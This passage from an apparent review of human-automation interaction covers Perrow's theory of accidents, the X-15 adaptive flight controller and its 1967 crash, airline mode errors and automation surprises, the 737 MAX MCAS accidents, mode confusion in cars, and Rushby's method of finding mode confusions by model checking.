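These figures overstate the problem in some ways. If the machine changes only one function at a time, each configuration leads to just ten others, and the number of transitions falls to 2,430. Testers can also find many faults without trying every combination. Eleven well-chosen configurations include every possible pair of settings, so testing them could reveal a fault that always occurs when two particular settings are combined. Designers can also forbid most configurations. If they allow only four, there are 12 transitions, which a crew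 could learn.

But the count also omits factors such as the weather, equipment faults and the order of events. With hysteresis, for instance, the same workload reading can occur with either of two configurations, depending on the earlier workload. Eleven tests could easily miss a fault that occurs only with three particular settings and a certain order of events, and testers rarely know in advance which combinations will matter.

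### Why small interactions can have large effects

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives the best-known explanation of how such combinations lead to accidents. The book grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and focuses on two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly and with little slack, so people have no time to stop and improvise. Billings uses "coupling" differently, to refer to hidden connections.

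A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled. A change to the timetable may have unexpected effects on several departments, but people usually have days to sort them out. A nuclear plant is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody can stop in time.

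Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure how complex or tightly coupled a system is. Critics also point to organisations such as aircraft carriers, which have run complicated and dangerous operations for long periods with few serious accidents. Adaptive automation adds connections between functions and can reassign work faster than people can follow, which could make accidents more likely, but it could also make them less likely by giving an overloaded crew time to think. The theory is a good reason to look for unexpected interactions in an adaptive system, but it cannot predict how often they will cause harm.

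David Woods used the phrase "apparent simplicity, real complexity" to explain why designers underestimate these effects. Automation changes the work that remains, although, as Prinzel explains, it seems only to replace a person with a machine in one task. *Pitfalls of Automation* lists several of Woods's contrasts between expectation and result. Designers expect automation to reduce people's work and the knowledge operators need. Instead, it creates new mental work, often at the wrong times, and operators must understand the automation as well as the process it controls.

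Woods especially criticized machines that are "strong" and "silent", meaning they act with a lot of authority and give little feedback. Operators find such machines hard to direct, so in practice they can either leave the machine alone or take over the whole task. Operators of an adaptive system with 243 configurations may therefore know how to use only two of them.

### Can a good interface hide the variety?

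There is a serious argument in favour of complex controllers. In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that a controller needs enough variety in its responses to match the variety of the disturbances it faces. Suppose 12 different disturbances can affect a process, and that if the controller always responded in the same way, each would lead to a different outcome. A controller with a limited set of responses can reduce the number of outcomes, but only so far:

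smallest possible number of outcomes = number of disturbances / number of responses

With four responses, the machine can at best limit the process to 12 / 4 = 3 outcomes. Keeping the process at a single desired outcome takes 12 responses. Simplifying the machine does not simplify the world, so someone else, usually the operator, has to provide the missing responses.

The operator does not have to see all this variety. Drivers of cars with automatic gearboxes, for example, rarely think about which gear they are in. *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I*, a paper from the control-system manufacturer Honeywell, similarly argues that designers of industrial plants should reduce the complexity that operators face, or reduce the amount of communication operators need and make it more efficient. The paper's reason is that people's capacities are limited and change too slowly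 to keep up with the plants.

This seems right as long as the machine stays within its limits and the operator never has to take over. A gearbox usually meets both conditions. But when a machine corrects a growing problem, it can also remove the signs that would have warned the operator, as the 747's autopilot did. In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force flew a machine that would be a fair test of the argument. It adjusted itself over a very wide range of conditions, hid this behind simple controls and eventually reached a limit.

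### The third X-15 and its self-adjusting controls

The X-15 was a rocket plane for research at extreme speeds and altitudes. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and an average flight then lasted about 12 minutes. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the tail surfaces to work, so the pilot turned the aircraft with small rockets. On the way down, the tail surfaces rapidly became effective again.

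Two of the three X-15s had control systems with fixed gains. Gain here means how far a tail surface moves in response to a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. The system compared the rotation the pilot commanded with the aircraft's actual rotation and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the difference. It raised the gain until the controls just began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, then tried to hold it there. The slight oscillation indicated that the gain was about as high as it could safely go at that speed and altitude, so the system did not need to measure the air.

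This is a limit cycle, an oscillation that settles at a steady size instead of dying away or growing forever. It happens because corrections take time. By the time a tail surface responds to an error, the aircraft may already be turning back, so the correction pushes it too far the other way and creates the next error. The swings shrink if the gain is below a critical value and grow if it is above that value, until something limits the growth. In the MH-96, a component called the gain changer was supposed to limit it by lowering the gain while the oscillation was still tiny.

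If the gain changer failed to do so, the oscillation could grow until the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, a condition called rate saturation. Suppose the controller commands a surface to move 20 degrees one way in half a second, then 20 degrees back in the next half second. The surface can move only 13 degrees in that time, so it falls short and lags behind the command. The extra delay makes the timing of the corrections even worse and can keep the oscillation going.

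The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces to control both roll and pitch (the up-and-down movement of its nose). If a pitch correction moved those surfaces as fast as they could go, the pilot lost control of roll. NASA reports that this happened briefly on two flights. One incident began with a fairly modest pitch command and some roll. The gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for those conditions. The resulting large, slow signals masked the rapid oscillation that should have made the gain changer lower the gain.

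Other weaknesses came from how the parts interacted. The control linkages had some slack, so small movements did not reach the tail surfaces. During a descent, the gain could stay at its maximum for too long, because the oscillation that should have reduced it did not begin until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's commands could instead push the gain too low.

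For most of its 65 flights, the system nevertheless worked as one would expect from the argument for hidden variety. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain systems in thick air and higher in thin air. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft controllable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown it unaided.

However, the system also hid changes that the pilots used as cues. Lowering the landing gear normally disturbs an aircraft's balance slightly, which confirms that the gear has moved, but the MH-96 corrected this automatically. Pilots normally have to pull harder on the stick as an aircraft slows down for landing, but in the third X-15 they did not. This felt so unnatural that they began setting the controls to push the nose down beforehand, to restore some of the usual feel. They also generally did not notice when electronic components failed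 in flight, partly because the system adjusted its gain to compensate.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs almost second by second Major Michael Adams's high-altitude research flight in the third X-15. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required tests of the equipment under flight conditions because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

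About 20 seconds later, Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments. Six seconds after that, Adams switched the main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally and took more of the flight data from the computer whose warning light was on. This information had no reliable backup at high altitude.

The disturbance also affected the controls. According to NASA's description of the MH-96, electrical noise could lower the gain, which the system used to decide whether to engage the small rockets. This is probably why the rockets worked only intermittently while Adams rocked the wings from side to side in a planned manoeuvre. The aircraft banked further than intended and its nose began to drift slowly to the right. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the effort of flying the manoeuvre with unreliable rockets may have kept Adams from noticing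 the drift. He then reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation.

Controllers on the ground had several signs of trouble. Data from the aircraft had become erratic, the altitude and speed it reported did not match the radar, and one team member had noticed unusually large control movements. But the flight controller kept telling Adams that everything looked good. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended installing a heading display in the control room, which suggests that it did not have one.

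Just under three minutes after release, Adams switched to a separate stick on the left that controlled the rockets directly. He did not correct the sideways drift. The evidence suggests that he responded to the attitude display as if it were in its normal mode, when it was still in precision mode. This is a mode error, which the next section discusses. Adams also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96, as the procedure for using the left stick required.

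According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), the X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams reported that the aircraft was "squirrelly" and, 22 seconds later, that it was in a spin. After three turns, it came out of the spin and went into a steep upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. With the surfaces saturated, nothing could effectively control or damp the aircraft's violent motions as it fell into thicker air. It broke apart 17 seconds after the limit cycle began, and Adams was killed.

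### The dispute over the cause

The traditional explanation is that the adaptive flight control system made the aircraft oscillate until aerodynamic forces broke it up, and The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) still gives this account. It reasonably describes the last 17 seconds, but it does not explain why the aircraft had gone into a spin before the limit cycle began.

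In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, a team from MIT and Boeing, later examined whether a better adaptive controller could have saved the flight. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, with a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the MH-96 developed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

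Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that measured more of the aircraft's motion and accounted for how far the control surfaces could move. With the same 80% loss, the aircraft completed the flight almost normally. They attribute the MH-96's failure partly to the lack of a mathematical proof that it would remain stable, and conclude that with their controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

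That conclusion goes too far. The assumed 80% loss could produce something like the accident, but other faults might have done so too. The modern controller was designed for exactly this kind of loss, so the test favoured it. The simulation also left out the displays, the controllers on the ground and a pilot who could misread an instrument. It gives good evidence that adaptive controllers have improved since the 1960s, but much weaker evidence about what went wrong in 1967. The later journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious and describes the work as examining "how and what if" scenarios.

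NASA later reopened the case to settle remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed and to reduce the risks to new aerospace vehicles. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the accident as the only one to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Using reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96, they trace it to interactions between the aircraft's systems and to oversights in the design of the pilot's displays and controls. Failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments affected the aircraft's motion and influenced the decisions by Adams that led to the loss of control.

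According to NASA's 1971 report, limit cycles had already been a problem during the MH-96's development. Late in development, engineers found that the control system of another X-15 could make the tail surfaces vibrate at their natural frequency. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so it needed a strong filter to block that frequency. The filter also delayed the signals passing through it, which caused limit cycles. To reach an acceptable compromise, the engineers had to weaken the filter and lower the range of gains.

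The later analysis seems more convincing than the traditional explanation because it uses more of the flight data and accounts for more of the sequence. High gain can also cause limit cycles without adaptation, as it did in roll on the X-15s with fixed gains. But Barshi and colleagues still count the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors, along with the design of its gain control, which allowed a fault in the system to interfere with the pilot's control. A system designed to find the highest usable gain will spend more time near that limit than one with a conservative fixed setting, so it has less margin for a mistake in a filter.

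Barshi and colleagues say the electrical disturbance started the accident. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission at the first clear signs of trouble, and that the limit cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96. They found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments, although the accident board had considered this a possible factor. All three kinds of undesirable behaviour appear in this account. The wingtip experiment malfunctioned, the gain control responded to electrical noise in a way its designers had not planned for, and the attitude display worked correctly but Adams seems to have misread it.

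### What the X-15 can show about automation that adapts to people

The MH-96 used adaptive control, not adaptive automation, so the accident provides no evidence about whether a machine should take over tasks from an overloaded pilot. If anything, Adams had an extremely high workload near the end and no system that could recognise it.

One part of the MH-96 does resemble adaptive automation, because it switched the rockets on and off by itself based on the gain. During development, engineers found that a sharp movement of the pilot's stick could lower the gain enough to switch the rockets off briefly, just when the pilot was trying to turn. They reduced the effect of the pilot's large, slow inputs on the gain and changed the rule so that brief dips no longer switched the rockets off. A workload trigger has the same weakness, since the operator's own actions can change what it measures.

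The case also shows how a system that compensates for problems can leave its operator less prepared for them. The same can happen when a system takes over people's tasks rather than adjusting tail surfaces. If an adaptive aid takes on more and more work as a plant deteriorates, without alerting the crew, their workload may stay normal until the aid reaches its limit.

A single accident cannot show that adaptive control was more dangerous than the alternative. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96 system. If every flight had been equally risky, the chance of the only fatal accident happening on one of those 65 would still have been about one in three.

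Dydek and colleagues' mathematical remedy is also difficult to apply to people. Their proof of stability relies on equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls, and flying with the controller does not change those equations. Ahn, Barakova and colleagues (2014), in *Interfacing with Adaptive Systems*, point out that people adapt too, like the drivers who began to speed once the car helped them steer. A workload trigger that works well during a pilot's first week could work quite differently once the pilot has learned what activates it.

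## How operators lose track of what the system is doing

Operators of a machine that changes by itself need to know its current configuration and what will change it. Most of the evidence on how people lose this knowledge comes from airliners, whose autopilots change modes without a command, although they do not measure the pilot. Adaptive automation also changes modes without a command, but for reasons that are harder to see.

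### How the gap opens

A 737 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without correcting the cruise altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where the computer should have started the descent. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path. This triggered an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft sped up to its speed limit. Sarter and Woods (1993) collected this incident in a survey of airline pilots, reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*.

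An automation surprise is an event in which the machine does something the operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how such events develop in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. The operator gives an instruction that has an unintended effect, or the machine changes mode by itself. The operator doesn't notice and keeps predicting the machine's behaviour from its old state. These predictions are often right for a while because both states produce the same behaviour. For example, an aircraft in level flight looks the same whether or not its computer is ready to descend. The mismatch becomes visible only when the two states would lead to different actions.

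Woods and Sarter found that crews generally realised something was wrong only when the aircraft flew through its target altitude or failed to descend, although they could in principle have discovered it earlier from the displays. This delay leaves them less time to recover.

### Mode errors and changes nobody ordered

One way operators lose track of an automated system is by mistaking which mode it is in. They may then make a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode they believe is active but is wrong in the actual one. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots used the same display to set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent. A target of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same as one of 2,500 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but was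 in the rate mode would descend almost four times as fast as intended. In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators considered confusion between these two modes one of the most likely explanations for its steep descent.

Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key, so users could make a mode error only by acting. An airliner's computer can carry out a long sequence of actions unaided, and a pilot who is wrong about the mode can also get into trouble by failing to intervene.

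The other way is an indirect mode change, which the operator did not directly command. On the 737, a pilot could tell the autopilot to climb at a chosen rate. If the aircraft could not maintain its speed at that rate, the autopilot switched to a mode that protected the speed and let the rate of climb vary. This is a sensible safeguard, but the aircraft then climbs at a rate that nobody selected. An indirect mode change also led to an MD-88 airliner's failure to level off, which the next section analyses.

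Both problems can occur together. In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft had entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending, regardless of any altitude limits in the flight plan. Pilots could activate this mode in three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous target. The pilot did this within 200 feet of that target, probably without realising how close it was. A few moments earlier, the same selection would not have changed the mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to get power from the idling engines.

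### Three conditions for a surprise

Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions converge:

1. The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its operator.
2. The operator's mental model of the machine has gaps.
3. The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Operators can keep up with a machine in three ways. They expect a change they have just ordered, they can predict one if they know the system's rules, and they can see one if the display is good. An adaptive system is designed to make changes without being ordered to, so its operators depend on their knowledge and their displays.

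Mental models have gaps partly because training time is limited. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Airlines also tended to use better training methods to shorten courses rather than to teach pilots more.

Feedback can be weak even when the information is available. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from its observability, meaning how much mental work people need to do to understand it. Poor observability is close to what Billings called opacity. In the cockpits they studied, short codes on the main flight display showed the active modes, but the autopilot's targets could be on a separate control panel or several pages deep in the flight computer. A pilot had to find these pieces, combine them and work out what the aircraft would do next. One pilot said changes could always sneak in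 "unless you stare at it".

Weak feedback also keeps operators from filling the gaps in their knowledge of the system. A pilot who cannot see why the aircraft did something is unlikely to learn the rule behind it, and will be no better at predicting the behaviour next time.

### Why the burden peaks at the worst moment

The escalation principle describes when these problems matter most. The more trouble there is in the process, or the faster events move, the more information people have to gather, interpret and pass on. If the automation also needs attention, much of that work comes at the same time. In an invented example, a pilot in cruise has to follow one mode change in ten minutes, which takes five seconds, or less than 1% of the time. During the descent, when the pilot has the least time to spare, there are eight changes in ten minutes. Each takes ten seconds because there is more to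 check, so following them takes 13% of the time.

Critics of adaptive automation warned that it would often change what it was doing when the operator was busiest. Whether those changes help depends on how often the operator misses one. As an invented example, suppose the system saves the operator 20 seconds of work each time it takes over a task, and the operator needs 5 seconds to notice and understand the change. If a missed takeover causes 90 seconds of confusion later, the benefit disappears when the operator misses about one in six. Above that rate, the system makes the work harder overall, even if it helps most of the time.

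### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the 737-300 in three ways, beginning with a survey that asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe surprises and features they did not understand. The 135 who replied reported 54 problems with entering data, many of them because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 reports concerned how the computer calculated a descent, including nine cases in which the descent did not start on time, and 28 described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with problems to report were probably more likely to reply, the survey shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

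The researchers then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft over 15 simulator sessions. The crews mostly mastered the basics within the first three sessions. Later, they struggled with how the functions worked together. Some of their knowledge was what psychologists call inert. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, did during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply this to an aborted one.

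For the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the second pilot and the air traffic controller, and the researchers questioned the pilots during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in less common situations.

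| Task or question | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the computer holds its target speed in the usual type of descent | 9 |

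The most worrying result concerns aborted takeoffs. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls back the throttles without disconnecting the autothrottle, the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure. Seven pilots did not know how to leave the approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.

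The researchers also switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Experience helped prevent some mistakes. Five of the six new pilots forgot at least once to activate a mode that would reach a target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

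Some of these answers may exaggerate the danger. The pilots only described how they would abort the takeoff, and some argued later that they would have held the throttles back by hand. The researchers had also chosen events that previous pilots had found difficult. The experiment is good evidence that competent pilots can have serious gaps in their knowledge, but it cannot show how often those gaps cause trouble.

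Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, simulated full flights in the more advanced A320 and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred with its newer automation. There also seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation was more autonomous and its functions were more closely linked.

Woods and Sarter explain that accidents can be rare even if such gaps are common, because pilots usually compensate, for instance by avoiding features they do not trust. Serious trouble also tends to require several other problems, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or an unusual situation. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, a good safety record is weak evidence that operators understand the machine.

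### Looking at the display without understanding it

Later researchers used eye-tracking to find out whether pilots look at the mode displays. Sarter (2024) reviewed this work for the US aviation regulator in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*. In a 2006 experiment, twelve professional pilots flew a simulated trip from Amsterdam to London with 418 mode changes. The pilots looked at the mode display within ten seconds of 47% of the changes, and ten to twenty seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked the remaining 40%. These results did not differ significantly between changes made by a pilot and changes made by the automation.

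Pilots looked at these displays 2.5% of the time in one study and 4.7% in another. A third study found about 12%, but it counted any time when at least one of the two pilots was looking. A display that rarely changes needs little attention, so low percentages are not necessarily a bad sign. The unchecked changes are better evidence of a problem, although pilots may have known about some of them without looking.

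The study that produced the 2.5% figure also tested whether pilots understood what they saw. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Three times during the flight, the experimenters made the display show a mode that was inappropriate for the situation, without changing how the aircraft flew. According to Sarter, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the display each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed the inappropriate mode.

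In another event on the same flight, a change of cruise altitude put the aircraft into a mode in which it would not begin its descent automatically. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many were then surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

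Telling pilots to watch the mode display more closely would therefore have helped some of them, but probably not those nine, who had seen the name of the mode and either did not take it in or did not know what it implied. Pilots spent far more time looking at speed, altitude and the aircraft's attitude than at the mode display, because those are the most direct evidence of whether it is flying safely. This is reasonable, but it also explains why they tend to discover a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to behave oddly.

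### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like the previous model. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

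All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present on the first flight, Lion Air 610. MCAS acted without instruction from the pilots. It could operate only with the wing flaps retracted, so when the crew retracted them after takeoff, as pilots normally do, they unknowingly armed it through an indirect mode change.

The pilots' mental model also had a large gap because nobody had told them that MCAS existed, and what they did know about the aircraft could mislead them. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that if the autopilot wrongly moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, pulling back on the control column would stop it, because a switch under the cockpit floor cut off the motor. MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so its designers had made it bypass this switch. Pulling back could therefore stop the stabiliser or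 have no effect on it, depending on which system was moving it.

Feedback was poor because no display identified MCAS as the cause, although the crew had plenty of other warnings. From the moment the aircraft lifted its nose to take off, the captain's control column shook loudly to warn of a stall, a loss of lift that can make an aircraft fall. Messages then indicated that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. All these warnings came from the same faulty sensor, but the pilots had to work that out themselves.

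The flight also fits the escalation principle. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer had trouble finding it. Barshi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stress, which is plausible but hard to establish from a voice recording. Meanwhile, the captain countered MCAS 21 times with a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back, apparently without mentioning it. The first officer may not have known about this when the captain handed over control. The first officer then did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

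The three conditions explain the crew's confusion well, but they do not fully explain the accidents. A faulty sensor started the sequence, and because the design relied on that one sensor, the system moved the stabiliser dangerously. Even a perfectly informed crew would have faced an emergency. The crew of the second aircraft had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, but also lost control. Better knowledge and displays make a machine easier to follow, but they may not be enough for operators to regain control once it is counteracting their inputs.

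### The dispute over situation awareness

Investigators often say that a crew "lost situation awareness". In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that such explanations rename what they should explain. If an investigator says that a crew missed a mode change because they had lost situation awareness, and the only evidence for that loss is the missed mode change, the explanation is circular. Calling the crew "complacent" because they did not check the display has the same weakness. Dekker and Hollnagel added that such terms are hard to prove wrong and easy to apply to almost any accident.

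In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance. For example, an experimenter can pause a simulator, hide the displays and ask the pilot for the aircraft's altitude or active mode. A pilot may answer badly while the flight is still going well, because the automation is flying the aircraft. Low awareness then predicts trouble if the automation fails, so the term is more than a label for bad performance. They also argued that it is useful to distinguish poor awareness from high workload because the two call for different remedies.

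This reply works for experiments, where researchers can measure awareness before anything goes wrong, but less well for accidents, where investigators usually have to infer what the crew knew from what they did. Sarter and Woods also pointed out a problem with the measurements. Asking pilots about the mode tells them that it matters, so they may remember something they would not have thought of by themselves. Sarter and Woods considered situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities" and wanted researchers to study those activities directly.

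The eye-tracking studies offer a way to describe more precisely how pilots lose track of the system. Mumaw and Billman suggest finding out whether a pilot looked at an indication, became aware of it, understood it, predicted what would follow and acted. "Nine pilots looked at the wrong mode and did not change it" is more informative than "nine pilots lost situation awareness", and can help investigators find a remedy.

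In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), Robert de Boer and Dekker used a survey of about 200 airline pilots to compare two explanations of why automation surprises people. One treats a surprise mainly as a failure by an individual who trusted the automation too much and monitored it too little. The other treats it as a normal part of making sense of a complicated system, in which people act on their best interpretation until something contradicts it, then look for a better one. De Boer and Dekker found that the pilots' accounts fitted the second explanation well.

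That agrees with the evidence that pilots can look at a mode without understanding it. However, a survey is a weak test of the first explanation, because people may not know that their attention lapsed or may not want to admit it. A survey also misses every gap that closed before the pilot noticed it. Both explanations probably apply to some surprises. The pilots who never looked at 40% of the mode changes fit the first better, and those who looked but misunderstood fit the second.

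### Mode confusion in cars

Drivers of partly automated cars face similar problems with far less training. Many of these cars combine adaptive cruise control with a system that steers to keep the car in its lane, and the driver has to supervise both. The automatic steering may switch off when the lane markings disappear, while the cruise control continues to hold the speed, so a driver who misses the change may assume that the car is still steering.

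Drivers also have less time than pilots to discover the gap from the vehicle's behaviour. At 70 miles per hour, a car angled one degree away from its lane drifts sideways at about 0.55 metres a second. If it has 0.85 metres to spare on that side, it will leave the lane in about a second and a half.

In *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), Mica Endsley, whose work provided the standard definition of situation awareness, described six months of driving a Tesla Model S. Despite her expertise, she experienced mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. A study of one car cannot show how common these problems are, but regulators and manufacturers have also treated mode confusion as a safety risk. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change its Autopilot software. One danger listed in the recall report was that drivers might not recognise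 when the automatic steering had switched off or had never been on.

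## Finding mode confusion with a formal model

Operators usually discover that a machine is in an unexpected mode when it does something odd, after its designers have finished their work. Designers can catch some of these surprises earlier by comparing a description of the machine with a description of what its operator expects. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how a computer can make this comparison.

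Rushby describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, which are sets of states with rules for how events move the machine from one state to another. For example, someone might control an outdoor light from inside the house. In that person's mental model, the light is either on or off, and pressing the switch changes its state. The actual light also has a timer that turns it off after ten minutes. Once the timer has run out, the light is off but still on in the person's mental model, so pressing the switch to turn it off will turn it on.

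A model checker is a program that looks for such disagreements. It runs the two state machines side by side and tries every event in every state they can reach. Because the number of states is finite, this covers every possible sequence of events, however long. Test pilots in a simulator are much more realistic than a mental model with a few states, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience in hardware design that a complete search of a simplified model generally reveals more problems than partial testing of the real system, and recommends doing both.

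### The climb past 5,000 feet

Rushby's main example is an event from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer reported the event and helped analyse it in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999).

One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after abandoning a landing, and air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture (the function that stops the climb at the selected altitude), and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a set airspeed instead. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the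 climb-rate wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

Turning the wheel took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and back into an ordinary climb, with nothing armed to stop it. The only warning that this could happen was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the mode display. At the new rate, the aircraft needed about 15 seconds to reach 5,000 feet. As it flew through that altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture had in fact armed correctly, but the autopilot had later disarmed it.

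### Two variables and an invariant

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables. The first, pitch_mode, has four values: vert_speed (hold a climb rate), ias (hold an airspeed), alt_cap (level off at the selected altitude) and alt_hold (stay at the present altitude). The second, capture_armed, is true or false. The model leaves out the aircraft's actual altitude and speed because only mode changes matter for this purpose.

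The mental model has a single variable, ideal_capture, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. In this model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, the capture controls whether the climb has a limit, and an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot turns it off.

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
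|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects a climb rate | pitch_mode becomes vert_speed | None |
| Pilot selects an airspeed | pitch_mode becomes ias | None |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | pitch_mode becomes alt_hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | capture_armed changes to its opposite | ideal_capture changes to its opposite |
| Aircraft gets near the selected altitude | If capture_armed is true, it becomes false and pitch_mode becomes alt_cap | None |
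| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If capture_armed is true or pitch_mode is alt_cap, pitch_mode becomes alt_hold and capture_armed becomes false | ideal_capture becomes false |

The mental model does not include the alt_cap mode. That alone is no fault, since a good mental model leaves out details that the operator does not need. To find out whether this detail matters, Rushby wrote an invariant, a condition that should be true after every event:

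ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)

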